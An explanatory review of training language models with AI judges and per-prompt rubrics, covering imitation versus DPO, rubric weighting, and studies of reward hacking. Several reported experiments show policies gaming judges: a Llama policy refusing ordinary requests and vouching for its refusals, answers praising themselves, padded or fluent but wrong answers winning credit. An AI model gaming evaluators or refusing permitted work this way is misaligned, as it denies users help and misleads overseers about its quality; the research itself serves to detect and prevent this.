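Sharma and colleagues trained base models, which could improve a lot by imitating good demonstrations. Many newer experiments start with models that have already been fine-tuned extensively, and imitation often makes those models worse.

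*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B both to write demonstrations and to judge pairs of answers from the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the student's scores on five benchmarks. The first three test how well a model follows detailed instructions.

| Benchmark | Before training | After imitating the larger model | After DPO with the larger model as judge |
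|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench | 82.6 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 32.6 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.1 | 28.8 |

Training on AI demonstrations lowered scores more than training on the judge's preferences on four of the five benchmarks, though the preferences did not help either when the judge used a single rubric. Training on the same judge's preferences raised all five scores when the judge had a separate checklist for each prompt.

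Preferences can help when both answers are worse than the student's own. Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Imitating the preferred answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found the same contrast when two 8-billion-parameter models learned from the answers of a 4-billion-parameter one.

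In a small experiment by Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B normally used about six bold headings per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two, it used 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the preferences reversed, it used about one.

The bandit does not capture this effect because it treats its actions as unrelated. A language model can learn from a pair that more headings are better, and then use many more than either example does. This improves its responses only if the change is in a good direction and training stops before it goes too far. The result is still compatible with the view in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that preference training mainly changes how often a model does things it can already do, since Llama could already write headings.

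*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a larger example. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B lowered its benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B scored 83.2. Using DPO to train the model to prefer those same answers over answers from Qwen3 0.6B raised the average to 72.9. The DPO-trained model also solved more competition maths problems at least once in up to 32 attempts, so DPO did more than raise the success rate on problems the model could already solve.

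The developers assumed the larger model's answer was better in those pairs, so no judge compared the answers. The result is evidence for learning from preferences, but it also suggests that a developer may not need an AI judge to create preference pairs. For another Olmo model, the developers added pairs judged by GPT-4.1. These hurt performance at first, probably because most answers were good and the pairs offered little contrast. They helped once the developers included answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

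Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a weakness in using the same two models for every pair. Any difference in their habits then helps to predict the preferred answer, whatever its quality. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a rule that favours bullet points, and guesses when the answers don't differ, will be right on

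½ + ½ · (0.80 − 0.30) = 75%

of pairs. A bigger dataset does not weaken this shortcut. In their tests on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, pairs from many models, ranked by a judge, raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Pairs from two models, ordered by size, lowered it by 0.1 on average. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the difference in most cases, so the benefit came partly from variety and not only from the judge's verdicts.

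The same shortcut may help explain the results of Sharma and colleagues, whose pairs always contained one teacher answer and one student answer. If GPT-4's answer nearly always won, the student could have learned from DPO to recognise GPT-4's style, which it had already begun to pick up by imitation. Training on pairs from many models, with GPT-4 still as the judge, would test this explanation.

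## Separate rubrics for each prompt

One rubric was enough for all the Reddit summaries, but a question about a drug dose needs different criteria from one about the solubility of boric acid. A rubric general enough for both can only list qualities such as accuracy and concision. Since 2025, many developers have therefore given the judge a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in rubrics. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric is a list of yes-or-no checks. For each check, the judge decides whether an answer has a certain feature, which is usually easier than deciding how good the answer is. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns such lists into a reward for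 reinforcement learning.

### How a model writes the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) then wrote a rubric for each prompt, using the question and a reference answer. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without outside information. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so most were close to the minimum.

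Each criterion has a short title, a one-sentence description and a category. The experiments gave every category a fixed weight:

- **Essential** (1.0): a critical fact or safety check.
- **Important** (0.7): reasoning or completeness that strongly affects quality.
- **Optional** (0.3): helpful style or extra depth.
- **Pitfall** (0.9): a common mistake that the answer should avoid.

One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no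 calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Notes that the test results show severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | no |

### A weighted sum or one overall score

The first way to compute a reward, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, has the judge check each criterion separately. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

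reward = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Answer A gets 1.3/3.0, or 0.43, and answer B gets 1.7/3.0, or 0.57. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria.

Answer A recommends five times the safe dose and still earns 43% of the reward. The instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one an answer must meet to be valid, but the weighted sum deducts only a third of the reward when an answer fails it.

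In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list of criteria with their categories and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can then give a low score to an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, whatever else the answer gets right. Implicit aggregation also requires fewer judgments. With 16 answers to each prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, checking each criterion separately takes 120 judgments per prompt, while overall scoring takes 16. However, the overall score doesn't show which criteria lowered it. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as brittle, though easier to interpret.

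Penalties are another way to deal with answer A. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software for rubric-based judging that accepts negative weights. The software divides the weighted sum by the total positive weight and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Adding a criterion such as "recommends the full 780 mEq within four hours", with a weight of −1, would lower answer A's reward to (1.3 − 1.0)/3.0, or 0.10, and leave answer B's unchanged.

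Pitfalls had a similar purpose in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but removing them left the score on the medical benchmark HealthBench at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model has difficulty predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. Their formula needs pitfalls that describe good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation, but the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a mistake, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. With a positive weight, it would reward the omission. Removing the categories raised the score slightly, to 38.8%, so the weights did not clearly help either.

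### Direct RLAIF with a longer list

Both versions are forms of direct RLAIF, since the judge's verdicts are the reward. They differ from Google's version mainly in the judge's prompt, which has a list written for the question instead of a short general instruction.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is a special case of their formula. If the rubric's only criterion is a match with the known correct answer, and its weight is 1, the reward is either 1 or 0. A program's verdict on that criterion is more reliable than a language model's verdict on a typical rubric, because a program can compare two numbers without error, while a language model has to judge whether, for example, an answer really explains a partial correction.

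Even yes-or-no verdicts are often wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash make 819 yes-or-no decisions about students' chemistry answers. It matched the human graders on 78% of them, or 81% when the prompt included five worked examples. People also disagree about yes-or-no criteria. On HealthBench, a GPT-4.1 grader agreed with physicians nearly as well as the physicians agreed with one another, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026).

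### Gains over a single overall score

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model with a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics with implicit aggregation improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% improvement would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

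The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is in one way the better evidence because that benchmark has an answer key. HealthBench grades answers against rubrics, much as the training reward does, and GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the final grader. The policy may therefore have partly learned to produce what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

A fixed list of four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful) did worse than the separate rubrics. The benefit therefore came from fitting the criteria to each question, not only from giving the judge a checklist.

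In a second experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. This let them compare model-written rubrics with the benchmark's own physician-written ones.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
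| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Reference answers helped least here as text to imitate, more when the judge could compare the policy's answers with them, and most when a model first turned them into criteria. Some of the rubrics' advantage came from the reference answers, since rubrics written without them beat the judge that saw a reference answer by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between model-written and physician-written rubrics is also too small to matter, since another run with apparently the same set-up as the 35.9% one scored 37.2%.

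Gunjal and colleagues also conclude that rubrics help small judges most. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, rubrics raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. But with a 14-billion-parameter judge the gain was only 0.1 points, so the pattern is uneven.

### Kimi K2 as its own judge

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used written rubrics to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), rewards for tasks such as maths and programming came from automatic checks. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 wrote several answers to a prompt, then judged them itself by comparing them in pairs against the rubrics and ranking them.

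The core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and objectivity. Two stricter rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer, since such claims are easy to write and might sway a judge. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for individual prompts. K2's judge could weigh most of the rubrics against its own assessment of quality.

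Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on preference data to prepare it for judging. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge with the policy's latest answers to problems that a program could check. The program's results can correct the judge's assessments of those answers, and training on recent answers keeps the judge adapted to the policy's current writing.

The method relies on practice with checkable problems also making K2 a better judge of essays and advice. Moonshot asserts that it does but didn't test this separately, and other evidence is discouraging. The larger judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained got better at judging pairs with an objectively correct answer, but hardly any better at predicting human votes.

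Moonshot's evaluations cover only the finished model. K2 won 85% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where a language model is the judge. It also ranked fifth on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 user votes. Moonshot reports no comparison with a K2 trained without self-judging or with a frozen judge, and no figure for how often the judge agreed with people. The results show that such training can produce a strong model, but not how much the self-judging contributed.

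Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics favour direct answers and penalise disclaimers such as "I might be wrong".

### Fifty training steps for $12

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a much smaller experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B on 80% of a set of 402 prompts with complicated instructions, each with about seven criteria written by experts. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each answer met each criterion. The judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps, or five passes through the training prompts. Each step used 32 prompts with eight answers each, so Gemini gave roughly 95,000 verdicts on 12,800 answers, at about a tenth of a cent per answer.

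The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. Reward hacking would normally make this score keep rising, so the fall suggests a problem with the training itself, such as too high a learning rate.

The score on the 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25. The researchers chose this checkpoint as the best of ten using the same 81 prompts, so the gain is probably overstated. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers from the original and trained models, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance.

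The policy improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed to meet some criteria about content and facts. Its validation answers were a third shorter than before, so it did not gain its higher score by padding them.

### What expert rubrics cost

Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Few developers can pay for that much expert work on every new set of training prompts.

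In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft the rubrics and doctors correct them. Three doctors first chose the better of two answers to each medical question. GPT-5.1 then wrote criteria to fit the majority's choice, one doctor suggested changes, and a second had to approve the result. The project produced 7,034 rubrics in 632 hours for about $15,000, or $2.16 and just over five minutes per rubric. At least two doctors reviewed each rubric, so each doctor spent less than three minutes on it on average, and some errors in the drafts may have survived.

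The doctors had also split two to one over which answer was better in 45% of cases. A rubric that fits the majority's choice can make such a disagreement look like a settled standard.

To cover more questions, Lyu and colleagues condensed the rubrics into 119 reusable principles. One principle is to state the limits of remote advice when only a physical examination could answer the question. GPT-5.1 then picked the principles that suited each of 16,872 new questions and turned them into criteria, without a doctor checking each rubric.

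### What model-written rubrics leave out

Rubrics written from the prompt alone made GPT-4o a worse judge of chatbot answers. Shen and colleagues found the same on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, where such rubrics lowered its accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. Accuracy may have fallen below 50% partly because of ties, which are common when both answers meet the same general criteria. When the rubric writer also saw eight sample answers, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

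*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written and expert rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers. Both the models and the experts worked from the prompt alone. Judges were about 27 points more accurate with the experts' rubrics. The models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria but often missed unstated requirements, such as including rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people or avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents.

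That gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary pairs. The researchers selected pairs that would mislead a judge, for instance because the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long or looked more professional. Many judges without rubrics scored below 50%.

Other comparisons find that models miss specialised details. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that rubrics models wrote from HealthBench prompts captured some of the general intent of the physicians' versions but missed specific clinical criteria. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for AI agent tasks, such as using websites. Model-written rubrics scored 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.4 to 4.6 for expert-written ones. The models sometimes left out unusual problems, such as a website that requires the agent to prove it is human.

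These results are consistent with the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that model-written rubrics trained a policy as well as physicians' rubrics did. The model that wrote their rubrics had a reference answer, which contained much of what an expert would have looked for. A developer without reference answers should expect weaker rubrics.

### Repairing a rubric before training

To improve a rubric, Shen and colleagues have a model split a criterion into narrower ones if more than two of the eight sample answers meet it, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to separate them. They then drop criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's or that repeat other criteria. The average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rises to 73.3%.

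Overlapping criteria reward the same feature twice. The full bicarbonate rubric has another important criterion, with a weight of 0.7, for showing the calculation step by step. If the judge decides that answer A also meets it, the reward for A, the dangerous answer, rises to 2.0/3.7, or 0.54, while the reward for B, the safe one, falls to 0.46. Shen and colleagues therefore give less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. This weighting accounts for part of their gain, since equal weights gave 70.0%.

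*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) improves the instructions for writing rubrics rather than the individual rubrics, which grade sections of scientific papers. A model looks for recurring faults in the rubrics, such as rewarding fluent text that includes too much, and revises the instructions to prevent them.

Sample answers reveal only the faults they happen to contain. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write bad answers that meet every criterion in the rubric. In one example, the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Once a second judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

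Repairing the rubrics this way raised accuracy across nine sets of answer pairs to 77.1%, from 70.1% with rubrics written directly from the prompt. Much of the gain came from the deliberate attacks, since adding sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric reached only 72.8%. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. During training, a policy may find gaps in a rubric that nobody noticed beforehand, and the attacks imitate this.

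## What policies learn when they train for long against a judge

A policy that trains long enough against a judge may find answers that the judge overrates. To detect this, researchers need a measure of quality that is not used in training. Human ratings are too slow to collect throughout a run, so most experiments use a gold judge, a stronger model that scores the policy's answers but never supplies the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design to study reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

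In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale applied the design to LLM judges, some of which reason before scoring.

### A gold judge and its imitators

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. The team then trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores. Some of these judges learned to give only a score. Others, of up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO, using the reward

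reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

Each judge then supplied the reward for three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. As in direct RLAIF, the reward was the judge's expected score. The policies trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set, alongside what happened to the policies. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

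| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained with GRPO only | 85.1 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained with GRPO only | 86.0 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 85.9 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 89.3 | rose |

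With judges that did not reason, most policies eventually got the maximum training score of 9 while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1. That range includes the 0.05 used by Lee and colleagues. Rubrics that the gold judge wrote for each prompt raised agreement by two points but did not change the outcome.

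When policies were trained against judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Only the smallest of these judges, with 1.7 billion parameters, still led to a decline in the gold score.

Agreement with the gold judge on the test set did not predict these results. The 4-billion-parameter judge whose policies did well agreed with it less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge whose policies collapsed. A fixed test set contains ordinary answers from other models, so it can't show how a judge will score the unusual answers that a policy learns to write.

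### High scores for refusing

The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge earned rising gold scores by learning to refuse ordinary requests and vouch for its own refusals. The researchers found this behaviour consistently in the 100 or so answers they read. The gold judge gave these refusals high marks, even though its prompt told it to give very low marks to answers crafted to win a high score. Several attempts to strengthen the prompt did not fix the problem.

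The policy had therefore hacked the gold judge as well. The researchers conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. Another reading is that judges that copy a model's reasoning also copy its weaknesses, so outputs that fool them tend to fool the model too. The other judges had weaknesses that the gold judge did not share, which is why its scores exposed the hacking. This explanation would account for the difference that imitation made, but the experiment doesn't test it.

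The refusals also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with another model's. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on the hard technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, also relied on text aimed at the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to o3 on both. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower, so training for longer does not always produce a strategy this effective.

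### When a model is the only evaluator

A model judge's win rate is therefore weak evidence of quality for a policy trained against a model. Several results in the earlier cases rest on such win rates, including the gains of self-rewarding models against GPT-4 Turbo. Moonshot reported 85% for Kimi K2's creative writing on Arena-Hard, less than the Llama policy got for refusing, so K2's high ranking among human voters is better evidence of its quality. Lee and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because people judged their final policies. Anyone who read even a few dozen of the Llama policy's answers would have noticed the refusals.

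Evaluating with a different judge is a weaker safeguard than it seems. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, but judges from different developers can also make the same errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own judgments of answers to primary-school maths problems, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A strict panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 55% of the wrong answers that this training produced.

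Maths problems are useful for such tests because a program can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies against judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the effect of 150 training steps on a policy with half a billion parameters.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
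|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool, but none of the 12 combinations of judge and policy raised accuracy by more than four points. Rewarding correct answers directly raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge had limited that policy's gains. The smaller policy gained little even from this reward, but it did not collapse as it did under the weakest judges.

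The wrong answers that passed were usually fluent. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right until the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

A judge can also be unreliable without hacking. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models to those by other models 55.2% of the time, while an LLM judge preferred them 98.3% of the time. The same judging method had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories. A judge therefore needs to be checked against people again when the models it evaluates change.

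Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help either. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had three experts compare, for 100 samples, the outputs from before and after training. GPT-5 matched the experts' majority 75.3% of the time, and the majority vote of three LLM judges matched it 69.2%.

### The cost of reasoning and comparing

Reasoning judges use a lot of computing during training because they write out their reasoning for every answer the policy produces. The 8-billion-parameter judge in the Meta and Yale study wrote about 980 tokens per score. The team used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, which comes to about 7,700 GPU-hours, half of them for judging.

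Shortening the judge's reasoning saved compute but lowered its agreement from 89.3 to 86.0 at about 200 tokens per score, and to 79.9 at 43 tokens. Policies trained against the judge with the shortest reasoning also hacked it more severely.

Comparing answers in pairs takes even more compute than scoring them individually. GRPO generated eight answers to each prompt. Scoring them takes eight judgements, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Training took about six times as long with pairwise judges, so the researchers tried them with only one policy.

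It is also unclear whether the reasoning justifies the extra compute. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against judges of different sizes and found that a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning led to the highest gold scores. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge was competitive, but a larger reasoning judge was slightly worse. These gold scores also come from a model, so they could hide the same problem as the Llama policy's refusals.

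### Hacking the judge and hacking the rubric

When the reward comes from a list of criteria (a rubric), a policy can exploit it in two ways. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be bad. In work at Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the training judge's verdicts.

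To separate hacking from real progress, the team looked only at criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, since the last check 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If a policy earns ten new credits of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
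|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the policy was mostly learning to earn credit it didn't deserve. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score improved for longer and kept its gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at about the same rate, which rose during training. This fits the finding in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that larger policies do not over-optimise more than smaller ones.

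Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required points. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the one the criterion required.

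Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubrics' criteria. In all four runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end. Because the method relies on the rubric, it can't detect flaws in the rubric.

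The researchers found such flaws even with the strong judge. When the panel could see the rubric, it preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had become nearly three times as long.

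The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should include is easy, but listing every way it could be wrong or long-winded is much harder. A policy can therefore raise its reward by adding claims, some of them false.

How much worse the answers became is uncertain. In the comparison without a rubric, the panel's prompt included instructions to mark down padding and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. These instructions counted against the trained policy. Human experts had checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, but not its overall preferences.

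*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the loss in quality to the weighted sum, which also gave the dangerous bicarbonate answer in the earlier example 43% of the reward. A policy that misses the most important decision in a medical consultation can make up the points with advice that nobody asked for. Grouping the same criteria so that an answer had to meet them together recovered a third of the lost quality. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of it, so length was not the main problem there.

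### Biases planted on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a single known bias in each training run. An ordinary judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the score if the answer had a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

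Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It began as early as step 68 for blessings on health questions and as late as step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. It began sooner when the feature the judge favoured already tended to occur in good answers, because training then reinforced both together. The order in which hacking began matched this pattern exactly within each dataset, but three runs per dataset is limited evidence. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) came closer to a prediction. In all 12 of its main runs with hacking, the flaw exploited first was the one with the highest product of how often the starting policy triggered it and how often it fooled the judge.

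The planted biases also did lasting damage. On HealthBench, the policy trained without a bias scored 47.4, up from 42.8 before training, while the one rewarded for self-praise fell to 36.1. Arena-Hard was again misleading. After training on instructions, the self-praising policy scored higher on it (10.5) than the policy trained without a bias (8.5).

Wang and colleagues then built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began. It can read prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, looks for a feature that has spread, and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run in which it was 82 steps late. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't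 measure false alarms.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. The reward uses the same remaining criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still checks the whole list in one call, so the method requires no extra judge calls.

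Dropout doesn't change which answers score higher on average, but it makes some rewards noisier than others. Suppose one answer beats its group on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another beats it on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. With the full rubric, both lead by 4. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 2, but the first is either 0 or 4, while the second is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows general improvement, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

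Qwen3 models were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested on other benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the gap is the training judge's score minus the gold judge's.

| Training reward | Best gold score | Late gold score | Late gap between judges |
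|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medical, half hidden | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science, half hidden | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it, and most of the gap between the judges remained. In both domains, the best checkpoint from ordinary training was a better policy than the ones dropout produced late in training. Finding that checkpoint requires a gold judge, which cost 20 times as much per token here, so dropout is most useful to developers who cannot tell when to stop training.

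The medical gains may also be partly chance. The team trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria hidden, and the late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. With no criteria hidden, the score was 23.2%, so only the first run showed a gain. The team ran nearly all the other settings only once. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are more convincing because they are much larger.

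Hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, probably because too little of the rubric was left. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group also did worse than the plain rubric.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken dropout because any copy left visible still rewards the shortcut. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and hid each group as a unit. This raised late gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where an earlier pair of runs gave the opposite result.

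Dropout only hides existing criteria, so it can't add the penalties for false or irrelevant claims that Mahmoud and colleagues found missing. Adding them requires changing the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026), described earlier, changes it before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites and reweights criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while keeping the requirements that the original rubric was meant to express.
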